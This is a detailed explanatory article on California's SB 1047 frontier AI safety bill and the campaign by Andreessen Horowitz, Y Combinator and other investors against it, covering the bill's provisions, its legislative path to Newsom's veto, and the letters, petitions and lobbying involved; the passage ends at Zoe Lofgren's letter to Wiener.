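# The venture capital campaign against California's SB 1047

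## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it reach the governor?

SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act) was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before the veto, several technology investors campaigned against the bill, most visibly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which invests small sums in very young startups and coaches their founders. AI companies and members of Congress also opposed it, and Newsom had misgivings of his own, which makes it harder to establish what the investors' campaign changed.

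A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, universities and other large investors and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. Most of these companies fail, so the firm's profits depend on the few that grow very large. Rules for companies the firm does not run can still cost it money, because many AI startups build their products on models trained by others. A law that made those models scarcer or more expensive would make the startups worth less.

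Most state AI laws of the time dealt with the output of AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, cites Utah, which required generative AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are synthetic, and Colorado, which required developers of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. Wiener's bill instead regulated how models were made. Fortune (2024) described it as the first U.S. bill to require companies building large models to test them for safety.

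In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that propose or champion it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risks; Economic Security California, an economic policy group; and Encode, a youth-led AI policy organization. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Its opponents included the venture capital investors, OpenAI and other labs (the companies that train the largest models), the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat like the bill's author, Scott Wiener. The two sides described the bill very differently, and the think tank Brookings (2024) noted labels ranging from "light-touch" to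 "authoritarian".

### Which models the bill covered

An AI model of this kind consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. In the official print of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model counted as a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

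The bill defined a "computing cluster" as a network of machines with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its peak, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their peak and would take longer. No publicly known model had exceeded that threshold when Wiener introduced the bill.

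From January 2027, a state agency could have raised or lowered the compute threshold by regulation. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. A startup that spent less than that training its own model would have stayed outside the definition whatever the agency decided. As computing got cheaper, some models trained with more than 10^26 operations would also have cost too little to be covered.

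Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, usually to adapt it to a particular task. It normally takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under the final text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, responsibility stayed with the original developer, whose duties extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Oddly, the clause on fine-tuned copies includes only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the far more common cheaper ones seem to be neither covered models nor derivatives, unless another part of the definition includes them.

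Derivatives mattered most for open-weight models, which the bill's opponents usually called "open source". Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw a model or change its safeguards after release, but one that publishes them can't recall the copies.

### What counted as critical harm

The developer's duties all referred to "critical harm", which meant one of four things:

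- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime;
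- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A covered model or derivative had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. The bill did not define "mass casualties."

### What developers would have had to do

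Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity strong enough for the model's risks, including theft by sophisticated attackers, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies on other people's machines that were beyond the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure before ordering one.

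The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test a model for the risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification by other people, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. The protocol would have needed enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff would have been responsible for making sure employees complied. The company would have published the protocol with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted, and the state attorney general could have requested the full version.

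Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

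"Reasonable care" is an old legal standard, roughly the care that a sensible person would take in the same circumstances. In its staff analysis for an April hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the existing general rule in the state's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. SB 1047 added factors that judges could consider, none of them decisive alone: the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how all this compared with the practice of companies with similarly powerful models.

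Other duties would have continued after a model's release. AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required companies to undergo a yearly audit by an independent firm from 1 January 2026 and publish a redacted report. Each year, a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a statement of compliance for the attorney general, with the first due within 30 days of a model's release. The company would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

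The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. Developers could not have stopped employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or retaliated against them for doing so. These protections would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. They would have applied even to warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill, and even if the company had broken no law.

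### Enforcement, oversight and CalCompute

The attorney general would have enforced the developer duties through civil suits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that barely met the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only to violations from 2026 onward. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders.

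SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to record who a customer was and how they paid whenever the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The companies would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved new thresholds, audit rules and guidance from the state's Government Operations Agency. The board would have had seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts in safety and weapons. The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to give researchers and startups computing power they could not otherwise afford. The consortium would have had until 1 January 2026 to report, and this part of the bill would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it in a budget.

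The official summaries of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that earlier versions of the bill were stricter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions between February and September, so an objection from June may concern wording that had been removed by August.

### From outline to veto

A California bill must pass the 40-seat Senate and the 80-seat Assembly in identical form. In each house it goes first to policy committees, which specialize in subjects such as privacy or the courts, hold public hearings and can insist on amendments. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee. If the expected cost passes a fairly low threshold, the committee puts the bill on its "suspense file", a long list that it clears in one rapid hearing with little public explanation. Many bills are blocked there, and others come out with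 provisions removed. The remaining bills go to the full house, where they ordinarily need a majority of all seats to pass (21 in the Senate, 41 in the Assembly).

Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 as SB 294, a bill that did little more than state an intention to legislate. SB 1047 followed on 7 February 2024 and met almost no recorded opposition in its first months. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 9–0 in April, according to the roll-call record in Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). Senate Appropriations placed it on the suspense file on 6 May (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*, 2024) and released it 5–0 with amendments ten days later (Open States, 2024). The full Senate passed it 32–1.

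In the Assembly, the bill went first to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which approved it 8–0, according to Open States. The committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a public letter from current and former employees of AI companies about AI's dangers, up to human extinction. Republican members voted neither yes nor no in all three of these committee votes.

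| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline, SB 294 | |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves | |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves, with amendments | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves | 8–0 |
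| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves | |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves, with amendments | |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's version | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill reaches Newsom | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

The largest changes came at the last committee stage, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) dates to 15 August. Further amendments followed on 22 August, six days before the Assembly vote. Published counts of that vote vary slightly, partly because Assembly members may add or change their votes after the roll call if doing so doesn't change the result. Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote on it again.

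By then nine senators opposed the bill, up from one in May, although it had become milder. Some of the new opponents may not have switched sides, since seven senators had cast no vote in May. The vote counts don't show who persuaded them, if anyone did.

SB 1047 passed at the end of a two-year session, which gave Newsom until 30 September to sign or veto it. If he did neither, it would become law without his signature. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size rather than by how people use them. The legislature had until 30 November to override the veto, which required two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had originally passed the Senate with enough votes to meet that threshold, but had fallen six votes short of it in the Assembly. The legislature did not override the veto, and had not overridden any governor's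 veto in more than forty years.

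## How did the investors rally founders and win attention for their case?

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from February 2024, but the bill passed the California Senate easily in May and few people outside Sacramento noticed. Pluribus News reported in *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* (2024) that by September more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill and the fight was making news abroad. In between, investors had told startup founders about the bill and asked them to speak up. They used podcasts, open letters, social media, a website and an event, mostly presenting founders as the people the bill would hurt.

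### What the investors had at stake

a16z was the loudest of them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009, and two of its general partners, Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, did much of its public speaking on SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener in August, a16z (2024) put its committed capital, the money its own backers have promised it, at over $35 billion. It counted nearly 100 AI developers among its funds' holdings, and wrote that several startups it had funded had received well over $100 million to pay for training.

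That was also the bill's cost threshold, so a few of a16z's companies might have become covered developers. In the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house* (2024), Casado told his interviewer, a16z colleague Sriram Krishnan, that he worked with a number of private companies that would be doing training runs of that size, and he called his own view of the threshold "fairly biased".

The firm also had ties to the labs. Since 2008, Andreessen had sat on the board of Meta, the most prominent American company publishing the weights of large models. a16z had led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and had invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Musk endorsed it. When a16z's partners defended open source for the sake of startups, they were also defending the business of companies they partly owned or helped to govern,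 though these ties don't prove that the firm was campaigning on any lab's behalf.

Y Combinator invested in much smaller companies. It typically takes 7 percent of each startup it admits, and by mid-2024 about half of those it supported were working on AI, according to Gardiner and Korte's 2024 Politico article, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. Hardly any company that young can train its own large model, so the danger for Y Combinator was that the bill might make developers less willing to release theirs. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, was well known in San Francisco politics, and its offices were in Wiener's district.

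Other investors joined in under their own names or through their trade body, the National Venture Capital Association, which sent a letter of opposition in August (NVCA, 2024). Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: our side of the story* (2024), which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, names Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman as influential opponents alongside Tan. Conway is a veteran startup investor and an ally of Newsom, and Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn. The blog's author writes that Conway's motive is unclear to them, since he had some AI investments but no more than many others.

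Few investors publicly took the other side. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has invested in AI companies, funded some of the groups that supported the bill, as Goldman (2024) noted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Pluribus News judged Musk's endorsement tepid. The camps also did not divide neatly by funding. Casado listed Hoffman among the funders of the movement behind the bill, but the bill's supporters count him as an opponent. Most venture firms seem never to have taken a position, which is not evidence that they agreed with a16z.

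a16z had published its general outlook in two manifestos. In the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Andreessen presents technology as the main source of human progress, argues that slowing AI down will cost lives, and lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he counts as enemies. He and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda* in July 2024, in the middle of the fight over SB 1047. There they argue that bad government policy has become the greatest threat to startups, that large incumbents can live with regulation and bend it to their advantage, and that the firm will support politicians of either party who side with startups.

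### The first critics and the a16z podcast

Online criticism of the bill began with people other than partners at large firms. Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, wrote in his newsletter, From the New World (2024), in early July that he had raised the alarm two months before. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, had been talking to Wiener's office well before that summer. He told Bloomberg Law, for *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), that the office had not taken the community's concerns to heart, and that he and others then decided to be "much more public". Followers of effective accelerationism, a movement that believes AI should be neither feared nor regulated, were also trying to organize programmers against the bill.

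Lengerich objected mainly to the bill's perjury provision. The version at the time required developers to state under penalty of perjury, before training a model, whether it would have hazardous capabilities. He thought perjury made sense for statements about the past, but argued that a developer could not know whether a judge and jury ten years later would agree with its assessment of a future risk. The investors soon took up this objection in a much blunter form.

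By early June, Bloomberg Law was already counting a16z partners among the bill's critics. On 6 June a16z released a podcast, Midha and Harris's *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024), in which the firm's editor, Derrick Harris, interviewed Midha. In the accompanying text, the firm noted that the bill had drawn little attention until the Senate vote, and asked listeners to read it and "spread the word". On 19 June it published an edited transcript of the interview as Midha's *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024).

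Midha argued that any fixed compute threshold would soon apply to small developers, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it. The $100 million cost threshold did not reassure him, since nobody had settled whether to count salaries, data and earlier training runs. He compared holding developers responsible for modified models to blaming carmakers for accidents in cars that drivers had altered. He predicted that startups would leave the state and that open-source research in the United States would be "completely crushed". He wanted the law to target people who misuse models, with no liability for developing them, and he wanted government to spend on defensive AI.

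Midha then urged people to read the bill and post about it online, because legislators do look at Twitter. He also asked Californians to call their Assembly member and request a no vote. These were ordinary lobbying requests, but many of the engineers and founders in his audience had probably never called a state legislator.

The interview reached the bill's author. In his public reply of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) quoted and disputed a line from the interview about civil and criminal liability. The a16z interviewer, not Midha, said the line.

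### The Y Combinator letter

Y Combinator took its first public position on SB 1047 on Friday 21 June, when it released a letter against the bill signed by more than 140 founders. Gardiner and Korte first reported the letter in Politico's morning newsletter for people who work in California politics. The letter went to Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, and Ash Kalra, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. Bauer-Kahan's committee had approved the bill three days earlier, and Kalra's was due to vote on 2 July.

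The founders thanked legislators for the amendments so far, then listed their remaining objections. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes their argument that responsibility for misuse should rest with "those who abuse these tools". They warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* (2024) summarizes their other complaints: the compute threshold was arbitrary, the bill would give companies a reason to leave California, the shutdown requirement could effectively ban open-source AI, and the wording was vague enough for judges to interpret as they liked. The founders asked for a "more balanced approach" but did not draft an alternative.

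Reports differ on how many signed the letter and on whether to count founders or companies. Politico reported more than 140 founders and ITPro over 140 companies, while The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill in California* (2024) reported more than 130 founders. ITPro found healthcare and finance businesses among them, so the letter also drew companies that use AI but aren't in the business of training it. Still, 140 signatures are few compared with the several thousand startups Y Combinator had funded by then.

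Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter a "grassroots letter" that had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours" and represented the voice of "Little Tech". Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford AI researcher, had already contrasted big tech with "little tech" in comments to Bloomberg Law two weeks earlier, and a16z used the phrase as the title of its manifesto two weeks later. The phrase helped opponents of a bill about very expensive models by moving the discussion from the handful of companies that would have had to comply to the thousands that might feel some effect. It also let investors with billions of dollars speak for the industry's small companies.

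If Lowe's figure of 48 hours is right, founders began signing around 19 June, the day a16z published Midha's instructions. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, started an online petition against the bill that same week. Coordination could explain the timing, but so would the privacy committee's vote on 18 June, which showed anyone following the bill that it was moving fast through the Assembly.

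### A website, social media and an evening with Wiener

Around 24 June a16z released an open letter of its own, and by early July it had a website opposing the bill, which Chau called its "opposition landing site". The letter and website were meant for a wider public than Politico's readers. Lovely's *Lies and deception* (2024), a hostile account written with the newsletter Transformer, says the firm urged voters to lobby against the bill.

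The day-to-day argument took place on social media. Tan posted on X that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect for AI in California". According to Goldman, when somebody listed the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and part of it focuses on AI catastrophe. Andreessen suggested that regulating open-source companies could lead to global war. Casado posted so often and so heatedly that Krishnan asked him on the podcast why the subject felt so personal. Casado answered that he had fought similar battles over cryptography and the early internet as a student, and had hardly spoken about politics in public in the 25 years since.

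Andrew Ng brought in his own audience. He was known as a researcher who had co-founded Google Brain and taught machine learning online to a very large number of people. He also ran AI Fund, which builds and invests in startups, so he had a financial interest in them. In a letter in his newsletter, *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* (2024), he described a fight for the future of open source and asked readers to join him in speaking out.

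In late July, Y Combinator invited Wiener to an event at its San Francisco headquarters. Tan sat in the front row while Wiener spoke, but the two did not debate, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's report, republished by GovTech as *Will California’s Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?* (2024). Jeremy Nixon, who ran the startup Omniscience AI, asked whether the bill might discourage companies from releasing models, as he said European rules had done. Wiener thought this unlikely because his bill was much narrower than the EU's law. Ng then appeared as a surprise speaker. He said that if the makers of electric motors had to ensure that nobody used them illegally, "I would stop making electric motors."

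Two federal antitrust officials also attended: Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department. Khan would not comment on the bill but said that openness in AI mattered, partly because building a model from scratch costs so much. Their presence suited the Little Tech argument, since both were known for taking on the largest technology companies. Wiener repeated that evening that he would still take amendments. Tan said afterwards that he had not changed his mind.

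### The veto petition

After the legislature passed the bill, opponents appealed to Newsom. By 16 September an online petition, *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), had 228 entries, though at least four people appear on it twice. The first three signatories are computer scientists at Berkeley, beginning with Ion Stoica. Most of the rest are founders and engineers, including some with only a remote connection to California, such as the president of a Linux club in northern France. Chau and Lengerich, who had been campaigning against the bill since the spring, both signed.

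More than a dozen investors also signed, including partners at Floodgate, AgFunder and Better Tomorrow Ventures and three people from a16z and its cryptocurrency arm. Casado, Midha and Tan were not on the list at that date. Seven signatories worked at Black Forest Labs, a maker of image-generating models whose first large funding round a16z had led that summer. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University.

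The petition's central sentence warns that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI and have "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but also on small business. Goldman quotes the same sentence, except for the last few words, from a16z's open letter in June. Whoever drafted the petition must have worked from a16z's text or from a template that both shared. The match is good evidence of where the language came from, but weaker evidence about the people who signed, dozens of whom added their own comments. Some were specific. The founder of a healthcare company wrote that it could not do its work without open-source AI, and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research, a developer of open-weight models, wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California.

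### How Wiener and the sponsors answered

Wiener had started courting startups before either firm's main letter appeared. He held a town hall on 30 May and a separate roundtable with founders, where he promised more changes to protect open-source developers, and he said he was glad people were paying attention. He told Politico that the quarrel with Y Combinator was one among friends and denied that the bill could send founders to prison. By July he was less relaxed, telling Goldman that the fight reminded him of the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

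Wiener also disputed the investors' account of how the bill came about. Midha had said it was hard to overstate how "blindsided" founders and investors felt, and Casado later claimed that the bill had been "kept pretty secret until pretty late". Wiener replied that he had released his September 2023 outline to get early comments, and that Y Combinator was among the first organizations he contacted. He wrote that neither firm had sent him detailed proposals as of 1 July. The public outline makes Casado's claim hard to defend, though many founders may have been surprised, since people building a company don't usually read state bills.

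The bill's sponsors seem to have underestimated the opposition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the three sponsoring groups, told Goldman that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive against requirements he considered very reasonable. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, believed venture capitalists would have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". His organization commissioned a poll in which 77 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047.

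Poll results on a bill few voters have heard of depend heavily on how the question is worded, and opponents released their own poll with very different wording. According to Astral Codex Ten, people from both camps later agreed on a neutral description, and Californians polled with it favored the bill 62 to 25. If that is right, the investors had persuaded much of their own industry but not the public.

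### Grassroots or organized from above?

The investors and their critics gave simple but conflicting accounts of the campaign. Lowe said founders wrote to their legislators because they were worried, and Y Combinator merely passed the letter on. Casado insisted that nobody at a16z, including Andreessen and Horowitz, had told him to campaign, and that he wasn't paying anyone else to do it. He said every founder he had spoken to opposed the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed SB 1047, told Pluribus News that the venture capital industry had activated a network of AI companies, producing an outsized campaign at odds with public opinion.

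Some of the opposition was clearly grassroots. Chau and Lengerich were objecting before a16z released its podcast, and Lengerich had first gone to Wiener's office privately. Ng and the Berkeley professors had their own reasons to care about open models. Founders whose products ran on Meta's free models could see for themselves why it would matter if Meta stopped releasing them.

The investors did the organizing. Y Combinator's policy chief promoted its letter, and even Chau, who also opposed the bill, described the signatories as startups "led by Y Combinator". a16z provided the podcast, the website, the instructions for calling the Assembly and a sentence that reappeared in the veto petition, and it had also hired lobbyists. Under Midha's Q&A, the firm printed its usual notice that such posts express the views of the individuals in them, not the firm's, but it sent its August letter to Wiener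 in its own name.

Casado's survey of founders is poor evidence of what founders in general thought, because people who talk to a partner at a16z often have the firm's money or want it. Founders in Y Combinator's program might also find it awkward to refuse a signature, since the firm introduces its startups to later investors. Nobody has produced an example of either firm pressuring a founder to sign, though pressure may never have been necessary. Bloomberg Law noted in June that not all startups had voiced opposition, and every count leaves out the ones that said nothing.

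Supporters of the bill organized in much the same way. *Join the SB 1047 coalition* (2024), a page on their campaign website, gave people a petition, a script for calling Newsom's office, and directions for sending him a message. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047* (2024), offered email templates. Each side thought its own volunteers were sincere and the other's had been recruited. Casado told Krishnan that a "big funding apparatus" of billionaires stood behind the bill, and Klein said something similar about the venture capitalists.

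It is harder to say how much of the attention the investors generated. Lovely, who thought the campaign dishonest, still called it "extraordinarily successful" at drawing notice to a state bill and building opposition. The timing is consistent with that, since the trade groups' objections had drawn little attention for three months before the founders and investors joined in. But the Senate vote happened at the same time and would have alarmed people anyway, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all drew more attention to the bill later. Astral Codex Ten credits a16z with most of the buzz on Twitter but doubts that it had the most political clout.

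Casado later gave himself a large part in the campaign. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) covers his remarks at a Fortune conference in December 2024. He said that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and "should be a voice" without driving the conversation. "But in that case I was actually driving the conversation," he added. He hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers from then on. An investor has some reason to exaggerate his part in a victory, but the remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement arose spontaneously among founders. Four days later Fortune published Casado's own article, *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024).

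## How did the investors reach legislators, members of Congress and the governor?

Only legislators and Governor Newsom could stop SB 1047. By August 2024 the bill was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which was due to decide on it on 15 August. Investors and their trade body wrote to legislators, and a16z hired a lobbyist. Nine Democrats in Congress also publicly opposed the bill that month, and some of their arguments were so close to a16z's that the bill's supporters suspected the firm of supplying them.

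### Letters to the legislature

a16z wrote to Wiener on 2 August, a month after he had publicly disputed its claims. a16z granted that he meant well, but argued that his bill would discourage investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Two more letters followed on 6 August, nine days before the committee's decision.

The venture capital industry's trade body wrote to Buffy Wicks, the Oakland Democrat who chaired the Appropriations Committee, and focused largely on the state's finances (NVCA, 2024). It told her that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that $31 billion of venture capital had gone to such companies in 2024 alone. California taxes investment gains as ordinary income, so its revenue jumps when startups go public and their employees and backers sell shares. The association warned that with the state in deficit, "even a slight migration"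 of AI startups could hurt state revenue, but it gave no estimate of how many would leave. It also raised familiar objections, including criminal liability, the "kill switch" and the danger of different rules in every state.

The other letter came from Engine, a Washington nonprofit that speaks for startups on technology policy. Engine (2024) addressed it to Wiener and urged his colleagues to vote no. Engine usually worked on federal policy but had followed SB 1047 since the spring. Its main objection was that developers would have to vouch for a model's safety before training it, when they could not yet have tested it, so the certificate would be "guesswork at best". Engine argued that attaching penalties to that guess would discourage companies from building models, leaving startups with fewer models to choose from and higher prices.

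Engine also doubted that the thresholds would protect startups for long. Regulators might raise them as models improved, or lower them as cheaper models became equally capable, and Engine thought either change would show that the thresholds were arbitrary. It liked CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, but wanted the state to create it through a different bill.

Coordination or the committee's deadline could explain the matching dates equally well. The two letters share several arguments but little wording. Later that month, Engine signed a joint letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the other signatories, including the Bay Area Council, NetChoice and Context Fund, whose founder had been one of the bill's first critics. On 12 September the venture capitalists' association, NVCA (2024), separately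 wrote to Newsom to request a veto on behalf of hundreds of firms and the companies they fund.

### What the lobbying reports show

Organizations that pay lobbyists in California file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State, listing the bills they lobbied on and their total spending. They don't have to report how much they spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024), so the reports can't show what an organization spent against SB 1047 unless it lobbied on nothing else.

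The table combines figures for 2024 from CalMatters, LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials this summer* (2024) and the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The amounts cover lobbying on all subjects. Google's half-year figure is twice its quarterly average. Meta's is the nearly $800,000 that the two companies spent together minus Google's share. A dash means these articles give no figure.

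| Organization | January–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $522,000 | more than $10.7 million |
| Meta | about $275,000 | nearly $366,000 |
| Amazon | – | more than $918,000 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | – | received $7 million from Google |
| California Taxpayers Association | – | received $2.75 million from Google |
| a16z | $39,750 (April–June only, unconfirmed) | – |

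Most of Google's summer total, the largest any organization had reported for a single quarter in a decade, went toward fighting two other bills, which would have made technology companies pay for California journalism. Google passed $9.75 million to the two associations in the table, which bought television and social media advertising against those bills. Google also lobbied against SB 1047, but Wiener told LAist that its effort "was not a tidal wave of activity" and seemed to take place mostly online, outside the Capitol.

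Wicks had written one of the journalism bills. In August she announced a deal with Google that replaced it, and her committee amended and released SB 1047 the same month. Neither article suggests that one negotiation affected the other. On 13 September, Google also gave $107,500 to the lieutenant governor and 39 legislators, including Wicks. The legislature had already voted on SB 1047 and adjourned, so the money could not have changed the votes, though it could have been a reward or an attempt to win future goodwill.

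The articles give no totals for Y Combinator, OpenAI or Anthropic. The a16z figure has circulated as the firm's spending on SB 1047 in the second quarter, but the state's reports don't break down spending by bill. It is more likely to be the firm's total lobbying spending for those months, or its payment to one lobbying firm. If the figure is even roughly right, a16z, the bill's loudest opponent, would have spent about $120,000 on lobbying in Sacramento over nine months at that rate, compared with about $640,000 for Meta.

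Lobbying reports are weak evidence of who had access, because people who call the governor on their own behalf, unpaid, don't count as lobbyists. An investor with the governor's phone number could lobby without appearing in the reports.

### Fei-Fei Li's article

On the day of the NVCA and Engine letters, Fortune published an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposing the bill. Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* that the bill would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and "little tech".

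Li predicted that developers would become defensive, because the bill would hold a model's original developer liable along with whoever misused it. She said the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", since programmers would hesitate to build on something that might be deleted. She also expected students and academic researchers, who already had far less computing power than the large companies, to lose access to the open models they studied. Li acknowledged that universities' own models fell below the bill's threshold, but worried that more public funding could push them over it. She also complained that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes, and offered to help Wiener write something better.

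Li did not mention in her article that she had founded an AI company, World Labs, or that a16z had invested in it. Lovely emphasizes this omission and describes a16z's claims as "laundered" through more reputable people, first Li and then members of Congress. Readers of an article about AI startups would have wanted to know about the investment, but it does not show that a16z asked Li to write the article or gave her the arguments.

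She had also been talking about "little tech" in early June, before either Y Combinator or a16z adopted the phrase. She had spent the previous year urging President Biden to pay for a "moonshot" in public AI research, and the passage about students and university laboratories reflects that work more than a16z's business. Of her arguments, the one about the shutdown requirement is closest to the firm's, but it was common among the bill's opponents by August. She could have picked it up from a16z, a Stanford colleague or social media.

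After the veto, Newsom named Li among the experts who would advise him on new AI rules, and the bill's supporters raised her company again. Teri Olle of Economic Security California called it "ironic" to give that job to an outspoken opponent. White and Korte's Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports Li's reply that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people building AI, including those at startups and universities. She argued that if their involvement was a conflict of interest, so was that of Big Tech's leaders, who had "the biggest seat at the table". This is a reasonable defense of her place on the panel, but it doesn't explain why she left her company out of her own article.

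### Zoe Lofgren and the House Democrats

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the day after Li's article appeared. Members of Congress rarely comment on state bills. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) says that he had not heard of her concerns until the letter arrived.

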